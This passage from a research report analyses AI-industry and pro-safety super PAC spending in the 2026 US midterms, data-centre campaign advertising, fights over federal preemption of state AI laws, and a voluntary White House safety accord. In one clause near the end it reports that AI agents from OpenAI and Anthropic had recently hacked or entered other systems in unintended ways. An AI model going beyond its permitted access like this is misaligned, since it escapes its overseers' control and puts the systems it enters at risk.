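The attacks on Bores did not work quickly. Nathan Calvin, of the safety advocacy group Encode AI, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. By March the network had spent $1.95 million on advertisements against him, and supporters of regulation had spent about $600,000 supporting him. A poll at that point put Bores on 20%, one point ahead of Lasher, according to Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*. Public First Action paid for the poll,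 and a one-point lead means little in a sample of ordinary size. Still, if the single-digit figure is right, Bores's support rose while the network outspent his supporters by about three to one.

Much more money followed. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that Leading the Future ultimately spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, while Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge gives a total of $21.3 million for the two networks, which would put Public First's share at about $13 million. Rogelberg counts $19 million for Bores from all pro-safety groups, including some outside the Public First network. On any of these figures, the supporters of regulation spent more than one and a half times as much as their opponents.

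Bores lost the nomination to Lasher on June 23 by what Calvin called a few thousand votes. Lasher won 39% of the vote, and Schlossberg finished a distant third. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres. In the victory speech, Lasher told the AI companies, "I won’t be taking my cues from either of you". By October, Lasher had endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, Hashim and Irwin reported.

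Leading the Future helped to defeat a supporter of the RAISE Act, but the winner supported it too. The group did not celebrate, and when Axios asked for a comment, its co-founder Josh Vlasto said only that it would keep backing candidates who wanted a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". Calvin took the lack of celebration as a sign that the network knew it had not caused the result. In Kovacevich's view, Public First wanted to be able to say that it had elected a champion of AI regulation, and it could not.

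Bores lost the race with only slightly more money on his side, $19 million against about $18 million. Leading the Future spent $8 million of that $18 million, and Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, gave the other $10 million in support of Lasher. Most of the money on Lasher's side therefore had nothing to do with AI. Rogelberg notes that Lasher was also the expected winner, so the result needs little explanation.

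The spending's effect on policy is hard to find because the two leading candidates broadly agreed on AI policy. Bores, who had an interest in saying so, told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". His claim is plausible, because the attacks gave reporters a story about AI companies trying to buy a seat, and every candidate had to respond to it. Lasher, who had received none of the money, could then use it as an argument against both companies.

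### The general election

Both networks had done most of their spending by July, and Leading the Future then avoided the contests that would decide control of Congress. A race is contested if independent raters thought either side could win it. In *Election results*, White counts races rated "Toss-up" or "Lean", the two closest categories, as contested and treats "Likely" and "Solid" races as safer. Sledge, using similar ratings, found that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October.

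Five per cent of even the final $79 million is about $4 million, roughly what a single Senate race received. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people disliked data centres and AI systems "no one asked for". Another reason may be that an extra million changes less in a close Senate race, where parties and other donors spend tens of millions of dollars, than in a primary. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, according to WIRED figures that Stan cites. It even spent $200,000 on Nathaniel Moran, a Republican who had co-sponsored a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act.

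The network's one large bet was on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Stan reports that two super PACs linked to the network spent $4.8 million on Graham. White's count, made right after polling day, was nearly $4.1 million for the primary runoff and the general election together. Building the Future, the committee that promotes data centres, put in $400,000 of the money in October. The Democrat, Annie Andrews, who called Graham "Data Center Darline", won the election.

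A smaller case in North Carolina shows how an AI network's support can be used against a candidate. Leading the Future had spent $509,000 supporting Laurie Buckhout in the Republican primary for the 1st district. Tech Oversight recorded that an advertisement in the general election attacked Buckhout for that support. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC of technology workers and activists who want stronger rules, spent $612,000 against Buckhout. Don Davis, the Democratic incumbent, kept the seat. Tomorrow Together, another new group that favours safety rules, announced $4 million of spending in October. Leading the Future therefore faced several opponents in the autumn, not all of which depended on people at Anthropic.

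Public First's side had its clearest success in Colorado's 8th district. The network spent $600,000 against the Republican incumbent, Gabe Evans, who lost to Manny Rutinel. Rutinel had also received $977,000 in the primary from You Can Push Back, a super PAC that focuses on AI regulation, although its donor, Chris Larsen, made a fortune in crypto. In Alabama, Public First spent $960,000 supporting Rhett Marques in the Republican primary, but he later lost to a Democrat in a district redrawn to favour Republicans.

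### Why win rates mislead

After the election a Fairshake spokesman told an industry newsletter that its candidates had won 86 of 93 races, about 92%. White then divided the races by how close they had been. Where Fairshake's candidate was a clear or likely favourite, it won 74 out of 74. In competitive races it won 10 out of 18, about as many as someone would get by tossing a coin. The overall rate combines the two groups:

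(74 + 10) ÷ (74 + 18) = 84 ÷ 92 = 91%

This is slightly below Fairshake's own figure because White's groups include one fewer race and two fewer wins. If Fairshake had lost all 18 competitive races, its rate would still have been 74 ÷ 92, or 80%. Fairshake could also raise its rate by spending in more safe seats. Crypto groups made 26 nearly identical purchases of about $150,000 each in 2026, and ten more in safe seats would have cost $1.5 million and brought the record to 94 wins in 102 races. Measured in dollars, the record is much worse, since about half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent backed candidates who lost.

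The AI networks' records have the same weakness. By early July, 25 of the 26 Leading the Future candidates who had faced a primary had won it (96%), by CNBC's count. Public First's candidates had won 10 of 11 (91%). Some of these contests were never close. In Texas, where a candidate who falls short of half the vote must face a runoff, Leading the Future's affiliate spent $1.26 million on two Republicans who won outright, as Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* pointed out.

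Public First's 91% win rate is especially misleading. The one candidate it backed who lost, Bores, accounted for between two-thirds and three-quarters of the roughly $20 million it had spent by then. Leading the Future had put a third of its spending into the same race and could count Bores's defeat as a success, but it did not get a representative who opposed the RAISE Act.

The table uses White's results to repeat the Fairshake calculation for contested seats in the general election. It covers races that had a clear result by the morning after the election, and it includes candidates whom a network had supported only in the primary.

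| Contested race | What the network did | Sum | Result in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future supported Darline Graham (Republican) | $4.1–4.8 million | Graham lost |
| North Carolina, 1st district | Leading the Future supported Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in the primary | $509,000 | Buckhout lost |
| Colorado, 8th district | Public First opposed Gabe Evans (Republican) | $600,000 | Evans lost |
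| Nebraska, Senate | Public First supported Pete Ricketts (Republican) in the primary | $263,000 | Ricketts won |
| Alabama, 2nd district | Public First supported Rhett Marques (Republican) in the primary | $960,000 | Marques lost |

Leading the Future got the result it wanted in neither of two races, and Public First got the result it wanted in two of three. Of the $1.8 million Public First spent in these seats, 47% went to races that ended the way it wanted. Five races are too few to say that either network was better at choosing or helping candidates.

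Including the New York primary, which was also contested, reverses the comparison in dollars. Leading the Future spent $8.1 million against Bores, who lost, so about 60% of its money in these contests would count as successful. Public First spent at least $13 million supporting Bores, which lowers its share to about 5%. Hashim wrote that safety PACs "won big" on election night, which may be fair for November alone, but they also had the year's most expensive failure.

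Even a win-loss record limited to close races would not show what the money achieved. If a super PAC's advertising raises a candidate's chance of winning from 20% to 40%, the candidate will still probably lose and the spending will look wasted, although it did far more than spending on someone who was certain to win. To judge the effect, one would need to know how each race would have gone without the money.

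### What each side made of it

Public First called the November results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts". Hashim expected members of Congress to be less afraid of industry super PACs, and thought strong federal legislation had become much more likely. Before the election, Leading the Future had described its aim as long-term. Its spokesman Jesse Hunt told Axios in the summer that it was building "a deep bench of pro-innovation champions", which it can do in safe seats.

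Some people close to Leading the Future had given up on the approach by then. In Stan's paraphrase, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in early October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The conservative site Townhall presented the remark as a confession in *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively* (Charles, 2026). OpenAI denies having given to any super PAC, so Altman was not admitting that the company's own donations had failed. He spoke a month before the general election, so he cannot have been reacting to the defeats in South Carolina and elsewhere.

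Jay Carney, who works for Ron Conway, told Politico that Conway, an investor and prominent donor to Democrats, regretted ever giving to Leading the Future. Hashim and Irwin, who reported this in October, think the network repeated Fairshake's mistake of taking money from donors in both parties and then making partisan moves that alienated some of them. By then, Brockman had also cancelled a second gift. If legislators fear a super PAC because of the size of its fund, losing donors may weaken it more than losing races would.

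### Did AI money, or anger about it, decide the results?

Nearly all Republicans in close races lost in November, so the results give little support to the idea that voters punished candidates for taking AI money. The Associated Press reported that at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts flipped from Republican to Democratic, according to *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). Democrats won a Senate seat in Kansas for the first time since 1932.

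White listed twelve contested races with crypto or AI money in them that had a result by the next morning. Democrats won all but Nebraska's, so party alone would have predicted eleven of the twelve results. Knowing the source of the tech money adds almost nothing to that prediction. Marques lost with support from Public First, Graham with support from Leading the Future, and Republicans in Ohio, Texas and Wisconsin with support from crypto. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group that belongs to neither network, backed Republicans for the Senate in Michigan, Iowa, Maine and Kansas, and all four lost.

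Rich backers outside AI also fared badly. *This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics* (Gioino, 2026) reported that Elon Musk's candidate lost in Texas and that the billionaires Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick Jackson lost their own races. Crypto groups spent over $170 million, according to *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (Grigera Naón, 2026). That was more than twice what the AI groups spent, and the crypto groups lost most of their high-profile races. An explanation that covers all these defeats cannot be mainly about AI.

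AI could still have mattered in South Carolina. Andrews chose to campaign against data centres, and the campaign would probably have dropped the nickname if it thought it was losing votes. A fairer test would compare Graham's share of the vote with that of other Republicans on the same ballot who had no AI money. If Graham did noticeably worse, the attacks or the funding might be part of the reason, though his own weaknesses as a candidate could also explain the gap.

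The spending may also have had effects that do not appear in election results. In the primaries, both networks helped many people who will now sit in Congress, most of them in seats they can expect to hold for years. White interprets gifts to candidates who were sure to win as a way to buy or reward loyalty. A member who would have won without a network's money may still take its calls. But open defiance did not seem to hurt candidates much. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, ignored White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill, campaigned against AI super PACs, and won a state senate race on the day Bores lost.

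Leading the Future's main legislative aim was for Congress to override the states' AI laws. Congress had not done so by the end of the campaign, so the group had no success comparable to the stablecoin law. Steve Scalise, then the Republican majority leader in the House, had told CNBC in July that overriding the state laws would be "the foundation of anything we do", but his party lost its majority four months later.

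## What do the rivals tell and offer the public, and what persuades?

Both networks argue their case on AI in mission statements, letters and issue advertising, but their advertisements for or against candidates are mostly about other subjects. Candidates and parties were more willing to raise AI in 2026, but they made it an argument about data centres and electricity bills, which were not the issues the networks were founded to fight over.

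### The case each side makes

The industry's case starts from competition with China. At its launch, Leading the Future promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority", Fortune reported. It wants one national rulebook for the same reason. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) summarises the argument that fifty different sets of state rules would slow American companies and give China an advantage. Building America's Future, which also wants a uniform federal standard, made this case in a 30-second advertisement that the Daily Caller News Foundation quoted. It blamed "liberal states" for losing the race to China, named California's governor, Gavin Newsom, and asked Congress for "one national rulebook" that would lower costs and keep the "jobs boom" going. The advertisement thus linked federal preemption of state rules, on which few voters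 have a view, to a politician many Republicans have opinions about.

Industry groups also claim the public already agrees with them. When Leading the Future began its $10 million preemption campaign in November 2025, Nathan Leamer of its non-profit arm cited "broad public demand" for a uniform national approach, according to Newsio's *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing ‘uniform’ national policy* (2025). The polls show broad demand for regulation, but not for cancelling state laws.

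Safety and watchdog groups talk about harms closer to people's everyday lives. In April 2026 advocacy organisations wrote to a group of Democrats urging them to refuse Leading the Future's support. In the passage Axios quoted, they listed rising costs, harm to children, threats to jobs, deepfakes and the concentration of power in a few technology companies. Tech Oversight Project's *AI Super PACs* (2026), an online library of the networks' advertisements, accuses technology executives of enriching themselves "at the expense of our jobs, children's safety, environment, and civil rights".

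Neither passage mentions the danger that AI could escape human control. Many Americans fear it, but so few base their vote on it that a campaigner has more to gain from talking about the cost of living.

Public First's own priorities are more technical. They include keeping the states' authority over AI, protecting whistleblowers, and requiring developers of advanced AI to tell the authorities in advance what they are doing, according to The Texas Tribune. Any of these would be hard to explain in thirty seconds, and the network's candidate advertisements mostly did not explain them.

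### Advertisements that leave AI out

Bellingcat, an investigative journalism group, analysed more than 300 online video campaigns for and against candidates. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes how one network could say opposite things to different voters. Leading the Future's committee for Democrats told people in Utah that Ben McAdams had "fought back against MAGA", Trump's political movement, while its committee for Republicans told Texans that Chris Gober was a "MAGA warrior". Public First's committees did much the same in Texas, supporting the Republican Carlos De La Cruz and the Democrat Colin Allred. None of these four advertisements mentioned AI.

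Some advertisements hinted at AI. A television advertisement for Gober referred to technology investment that would help "defeat China", The Texas Tribune reported, and one for Jessica Steinmann promised to "promote and advance American innovation". Steinmann's website was much more explicit, with a section on cutting regulation so that the United States would dominate China in AI. Allred's website had a chatbot, built on Anthropic's Claude and presented as Allred's six-month-old puppy, that offered to explain the candidate's plans for AI. Voters could therefore find out where these candidates stood on AI, but only if they looked for the information.

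Leading the Future's campaign against Alex Bores did address AI policy at first. An early advertisement warned that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules", according to Michigan Public. The network also attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company that supplies Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that carries out immigration raids. "ICE is powered by Bores' tech," said the narrator of an advertisement that Wright described for CNN. Palantir's co-founder Joe Lonsdale backs Leading the Future. Bores says he left Palantir because he opposed its work for ICE.

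Public First's committee for Democrats responded with an ad that was also about ICE. Its narrator accused "right-wing billionaires" of propping up ICE raids and trying to buy the seat, according to *Ads funded by AI industry are flooding the 2026 election*, NBC News Clone's adaptation of an NBC News story. The two networks exist because of a dispute over AI regulation, but by then they were arguing about which side was closer to ICE.

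The Texas Tribune connects the advertisements' silence about AI with polls showing that most voters are sceptical of it. That may explain Leading the Future's advertisements, but not Public First's, because most voters agree with Public First about regulation. The low priority voters give AI fits both networks better. Brad Carson of Public First told NBC that AI "isn't the first thing on every voter's mind" and that people worry about the cost of living and corruption, though he considers those concerns inseparable from AI. NBC also noted that groups concerned with Israel, cryptocurrency and the environment have long campaigned on whatever issues move local voters.

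The method uses public opinion without trying to change it. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, told NBC that it chooses candidates by questionnaire and by their record on AI. Its advertisements, however, draw on what local voters already feel about Trump or ICE. These advertisements fail the first criterion for the leverage hypothesis, that rivals pay to shape opinion on AI, and they do not commit the winner to anything on AI.

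Experts who spoke to The Texas Tribune disagreed about what the donors get. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center for Justice, which studies money in politics, expected policymakers to listen to the industry and perhaps to fear angering it. Brian Roberts, a professor of government at the University of Texas at Austin, thought the groups were simply electing "kindred spirits" who already agreed with them. Neither account involves voters pressing the new member of Congress on AI.

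Opponents can raise AI even when a political network leaves it out of its advertisements. Public First spent more than $1.6 million to help Valerie Foushee, a Democratic representative from North Carolina, in a primary where a proposed data centre was a local dispute. Its advertisement was about immigration raids and Trump. The challenger, Nida Allam, called for a moratorium on data centres, and her allies at Justice Democrats, a progressive group, ran an advertisement criticising Foushee for accepting the AI industry's support. Public First's money came from the side that wants stricter AI rules, but viewers who heard only that it was "AI money" had no way to know that.

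### How the parties took it up

Most candidates who raised AI talked about data centres. Advertisements mentioned them a handful of times in January 2026, 62 times in June and about 164 times in August, according to NPR's *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026), which used figures from the tracking firm AdImpact. By then the Republican side had spent about $22 million and the Democratic side about $21 million. But more than half of the Republican money went to Georgia, where six of the nine advertisements in the race for governor attacked Burt Jones, a Republican who lost the party's runoff.

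That balance was gone by the general election. Otterbein and Thompson (2026), in *Data centers fuel $173 million midterm ad war*, report that Democrats spent $140 million on advertisements about data centres and Republicans $28 million. Nearly all were negative, and AdImpact could not identify any that made an overtly positive case for data centres when the reporters asked. The $173 million total is more than twice what all the AI super PACs spent on candidates for Congress, so voters heard far more about data centres from parties, candidates and their allies than from the super PACs.

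Sherrod Brown, who was trying to return to the Senate from Ohio, ran advertisements calling the Republican senator, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers in Ohio". In August the Republicans' Senate campaign committee sent leading AI companies a private memo about the race. Isenstadt (2026) obtained the memo for *GOP warns AI companies that data centers are politically radioactive*. The committee wrote that if Husted lost and data centres got the blame, politicians across the country "will not go near the next one". It told the companies to explain to voters "who benefits, who pays, and why a community should want one".

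Democrats later spent nearly $28 million on data-centre advertisements in Ohio, and Republicans spent nothing. Husted had promoted data centres as lieutenant governor, but by then he had introduced a bill to protect households from the higher electricity rates they can cause. He told an interviewer that this was "not really a shift". Brown won, but nearly all Republicans in close races lost that year, so the result alone cannot show that the attack worked. The memo is better evidence because it shows party officials pressing their own industry allies during the campaign.

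Other Republicans joined the attack. A committee supporting Byron Donalds, who was running for governor of Florida, spent over $2.5 million on an advertisement in which he promised to protect families from "data centers that jack up utility rates". Leading the Future had funded a group that supported Donalds, according to Michigan Public. Isenstadt (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Trump's pollster advised Republican candidates in September to emphasise conditions on data-centre development. Michael Franz of the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, told NPR that the subject lets Republicans oppose big corporations, Democrats talk about the environment, and both talk about affordability.

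The House Majority PAC, which works to elect House Democrats, built its strategy around portraying data-centre developers as a "reviled villain" while taking millions of dollars from the industry's executives and investors, according to Shaw (2026), in *House Dems’ Super PAC Attacks Republicans Over Data Center Money*. A newer super PAC, Tomorrow Together, targeted four vulnerable House Republicans. Its founders were betting that voters were angrier about AI than either party realised, according to Raw Story's *Democrats target four Republicans over 'nitroglycerin' issue that 'voters hate'* (2026).

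Consultants in three of the most competitive House races privately told Democrats not to talk about regulating the companies that build AI models, for fear that technology groups would spend heavily against them, according to a mid-September Politico story quoted in *Consultants Urge Democrats to Dodge AI Debate* (Goddard, 2026). Leading the Future then spent very little in close races, so the consultants overestimated the danger. But if candidates followed the advice, the network got some of what it wanted without buying advertisements. Candidates attacked data centres, on which both parties' voters agreed with them, and had a reason to avoid the disputes over safety rules and preemption that divide the companies. Campaigns therefore offered voters a narrower set of policies than pollsters had found they wanted, which illustrates Schattschneider's point about defining the alternatives.

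### How prominent was technology in the advertising?

Data centres are more prominent in political advertising than ever before, but they are still a small part of it. Greenwood (2026), in *AI Data Centers Emerge as a Hot Topic for Political Ads*, cites an Absecon Group count of more than 700 candidates who had run digital advertisements about data centres by late September. The $173 million spent on data-centre advertisements in the general election is less than 2% of the more than $11 billion of political advertising that Koltai reports for the election cycle.

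Wesleyan Media Project's *Dems Lag in Senate Ad Spending* (2026) reports that cost of living and taxes were the most-mentioned issues in congressional advertisements in September. The project's *Discussion of Government Ethics Peaks in 2026, Driven by Pro-Democratic Advertising* (2026) reports more discussion of government ethics in federal general-election advertising than in any cycle back to 2012, and attributes the rise to pro-Democratic advertising. Attacks on technology companies fit easily into both subjects. Tech Oversight says the most common theme links "Big Tech" to either household costs or corruption in Washington. In Alaska, the Democratic Senate candidate Mary Peltola said that Big Tech's data centres were pushing up bills.

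Tech Oversight's count of 136 races covers 125 Democratic campaigns and 28 Republican ones, so both parties used the message in at least 17 races. A race could be counted in *The AI Election* without any candidate having mentioned AI, because the search terms it lists include "data center", "big tech", "surveillance" and "online safety", but not "AI". The group thinks it missed some races because it could not monitor streaming television and had no access to AdImpact's data.

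### Arguments and material offers

Households can check a promise to pay their electricity costs against their bills, which they can't do with an argument about China. But the promise's value depends on whether anyone can enforce it. Most of the offers in the data-centre dispute came from politicians, and few were binding.

| What people would get | Who offered it | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
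| Companies pay for what their data centres consume | Build American AI, Leading the Future's non-profit, August 2026 | No. The group said which policies it would support |
| An end to data centres making energy bills "skyrocket" | A committee supporting David Crowley, Democratic candidate for governor of Wisconsin | No. It was a campaign promise |
| A "ratepayer protection plan" | A committee supporting Byron Donalds | No. It was a campaign promise |
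| Data centres cover their own energy costs | The House of Representatives, which passed a bill in September 2026 with votes from both parties | Only if the Senate and the president also approve it |
| "Strict guardrails" for building data centres | Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, by executive order in August 2026 | Yes, though a later governor could withdraw it |

Build American AI made its offer in a campaign on which it planned to spend millions of dollars, starting in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026) reports that the group praised Texas governor Greg Abbott's approach of making companies pay for what they consume. This was a real concession from a network founded to resist regulation. But Build American AI runs no data centres, so its endorsement doesn't give households a claim against the companies that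 do. It also named Georgia as a model, partly for its tax exemptions for data centres, even though advertisements from both parties attacked tax breaks.

The House bill would turn the promise into a legal duty. *House passes bill to shield households from data center energy costs* (Merino, 2026) describes it as a bipartisan attempt to make data centres cover their energy costs. Industry allies could support it without giving up much of what they wanted, because companies that pay for their own electricity can still build data centres and can still release models without outside tests. A Republican operative told NPR that the most popular of the party's possible messages was data centres that "pay for their own energy".

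Larger offers, such as a public wealth fund, retraining or free access to AI, would raise the same question of enforcement. A company that gives away access can stop at any time. A fund that owned shares in AI companies by law would be much harder to take back, and a law requiring developers to pay for retraining would fall between the two.

Voters can enforce campaign promises only at the next election. Gioino (2026) argues in *Voters want relief from rising power bills* that Democrats now have to deliver relief without stalling the AI investment that is helping to drive the economy. Tech Oversight warned the party before the vote that returning to Silicon Valley fundraisers would betray its promises and lose it support in 2028.

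### Does any of it persuade people?

Leading the Future believes that people who use AI more will worry about it less, and it has publicised a favourable poll. RMG Research surveyed 1,000 registered voters online for the network in May 2026 and found that 52% expected AI to have a positive impact and 36% a negative one, according to Axios' *OpenAI-linked PAC doubles down in Kentucky* (2026). Among Republicans, 60% were positive. Pew's poll three months earlier found far more pessimists than optimists about AI's effect on society. The two questions differed, and Leading the Future had an interest in a favourable answer, so its poll is weak evidence against several independent ones. Americans' use of AI and their worry about it have also been rising together, which counts against the network's theory that use reduces worry.

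Even a perfect poll of this kind could not show that a message changes minds. That takes an experiment, in which researchers choose at random who sees the message and then compare their answers with those of people who did not see it. Such experiments need large samples. Suppose the researchers split 1,000 people into two equal groups and about half of each group supports a policy. The margin of error on the difference between the groups is then about 6 points:

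1.96 × √(0.25/500 + 0.25/500) ≈ 0.062

A 3-point rise in support would be a good result for an advertisement, but a test of that size could easily miss it. Reducing the margin of error to 2 points would require about 4,800 people in each group. Even then, the test would measure opinion only shortly after viewing, unless the researchers surveyed the same people again later.

Tech Oversight offers indirect evidence that this message works. More than a hundred Democratic campaigns chose it, and the group argues that campaigns poll and test a message before spending heavily on it. The argument has some merit, but the group gives no test results, and campaigns also copy one another and follow the same consultants. A message can also win votes without changing anyone's opinion, for example by reminding voters who already dislike data centres which candidate supports them.

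The lack of positive advertisements is more telling. Technology companies and their allies had plenty of money and a strong interest in defending data centres, and Republicans in Ohio urgently needed a defence, yet AdImpact could not find a commercial that plainly made the case. Build American AI's campaign does not necessarily contradict this, because it presented its message as protecting families and communities as well as supporting building. Professionals on both sides seem to have concluded that praising data centres would lose votes, and they had more private research than anyone outside the campaigns. But they learned how to win an election in 2026, which is different from learning what would change people's views of AI.

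### What company leaders say

Company leaders also shape how people see AI, and they have undercut the industry's advertising. In August 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman complained on a podcast that many of the people building AI had been telling the public there was "a 25% chance we're going to destroy the world" and that they would race ahead anyway, before "those bad guys" did. Others had said that half of all jobs would soon disappear. Altman said the result "seems really scary" and that AI leaders had not explained the technology well. In the quoted remarks, he blamed the field as a whole. Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman just admitted he was "wrong" about AI* combined these remarks in its headline with a separate admission that he had been wrong to expect much faster disruption of the software business after GPT-4 in 2023.

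The calmer tone did not last, and within weeks Altman had publicly backed Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown. Koltai cites an October Reuters story reporting that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was urging safeguards for AI while a group he funds opposed regulation. Some executives may have become more worried over the summer. Whatever their reasons, such warnings are awkward for Leading the Future, because it can dismiss a campaigner's alarm as exaggeration much more easily than a warning from one of its largest donors.

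## How do governments compete for the same public?

Governments want the public's support on AI as much as companies do. They can also make binding rules, and voters can remove their leaders. In the United States, the president, members of Congress, governors and state attorneys general answer to different groups of voters, so some can gain by opposing AI companies while others side with the industry.

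### Washington against the states

The first federal attempt to stop states from regulating AI passed the House of Representatives partly because few people noticed it. It was a ten-year ban included in Trump's budget bill, which the House passed by one vote in May 2025. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for the bill, said afterwards that she had not known about the ban and would have voted no if she had. Culpepper's theory predicts that business does well when the public is paying little attention.

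The ban did much worse once people began arguing about it. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors wrote to Congress against it. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, attacked it on his podcast, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it too blunt in the *New York Times*. Its main supporter in the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas, then agreed with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee on a five-year version with exceptions for child safety and for laws protecting people's voices and likenesses, which matter to Nashville's musicians. Blackburn abandoned the deal a day later, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

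That margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz also voted to remove the ban once it was certain to lose. Bargaining nearly saved the ban, and the people who broke the bargain were mostly state officials and conservative activists who said they were defending families. Ordinary voters figured mainly in other people's arguments. The vote still loosely meets three of the four criteria for the leverage hypothesis: a decision changed, it went against a well-funded industry, and division among the powerful helped to cause it. It does not meet the fourth, that rivals pay to shape opinion, because neither AI network existed yet.

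Republican leaders tried again that autumn, this time through the annual defence bill. By then Leading the Future was running its $10 million advertising campaign for preemption, but the leaders dropped the idea in early December because it lacked support.

Trump responded with an executive order on December 11, after posting on social media that there must be "only One Rulebook". A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so the order set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered onerous. It also called for a draft federal law that would override state rules but leave state child-safety laws alone. Public opinion may well explain that exception, though it did not decide whether Trump issued the order. Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, objected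 that only Congress could override the states. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act the following week.

By June 2026 supporters of preemption in the House were offering new requirements for large AI developers in return for it. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) explains that it would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on how people use or deploy them. It would also require large developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. A document from Trahan's office said that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", and that state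 attorneys general could still enforce the resulting standards.

The safety group Americans for Responsible Innovation, whose president is Brad Carson of the Public First network, began advertising to Trahan's voters in Massachusetts that week, urging her "to oppose a ban on state AI legislation", but she released the draft anyway. Carson called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn today's minimum standard for state laws into a federal maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but also opposed preemption.

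The advertisements therefore failed in their immediate purpose. But in a year the proposal had gone from a ten-year ban with nothing in return to a three-year ban with federal duties attached. Ordinary bargaining explains much of that change, because a bipartisan bill has to offer Democrats something. The earlier defeats had also shown that a simple ban could not pass.

Congress passed no such law before the election. In late September, the only AI measure it could plausibly have finished in time was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). Democrats will control both chambers from January. Smith and colleagues (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the patchwork of state laws to continue but think a federal standard is now possible.

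Each side can block what the other wants most. Democrats can refuse to pass preemption, and Trump can veto new rules for AI companies. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes, so Democrats would need many Republican votes. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sees this standoff as an opening for a light-touch law (Londono 2026, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*). The obvious bargain would again trade federal safeguards for limits on state laws.

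Without that bargain, the state laws stay in force. This helps opponents of preemption, who only need enough public pressure to make legislators hesitate. People who want a strong federal law need enough pressure to make a majority act and a reluctant president sign.

### A new name and a voluntary accord

In mid-September 2026, Trump was dismissing warnings about AI as a "HOAX" and describing himself as the only control that AI needed, according to *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals* (Colvin, 2026). On September 29, he tried a more conciliatory approach, announcing a safety agreement at the White House alongside the heads of large technology companies. The same day, he ordered the government to stop saying "AI".

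*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the order directed federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" instead, and that Trump asked Congress to write the new term into law. Governments have also renamed AI institutes for similar reasons. In 2025 Britain and the United States both dropped "safety" from the names of theirs. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

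"Super Intelligence" is an odd choice for reassuring people. Researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI that greatly surpasses humans at nearly everything, and campaigners use it for what they want to prevent. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a safety group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agreed it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The official term now covers both that technology and a chatbot that helps someone find a tax form. This might make the feared technology seem familiar or the chatbot seem alarming. A pollster could test this by asking half of a sample about "AI" and the other half about "Super Intelligence".

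That day, the White House also launched America.gov, an AI-based way to reach federal services, at an event whose sponsors included Google and Meta. Trump said, without giving evidence, that the tool could not "in theory, be hacked into", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

Trump signed the one-page safety agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", which Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) describes as internal controls, internal and external audits, and scrutiny by boards. Independent auditors are to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. The companies also promised to work to stop their systems from hacking or entering other systems in unintended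 ways, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had recently done.

Critics call the accord self-regulation because no public authority enforces it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and Basu summed up its terms as telling companies to police themselves. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and also praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

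The table compares the accord with California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the House draft. The details of the House draft come from Roll Call.

| Measure | Status | Main duties for large developers | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger; protect whistleblowers | Up to $1 million per violation |
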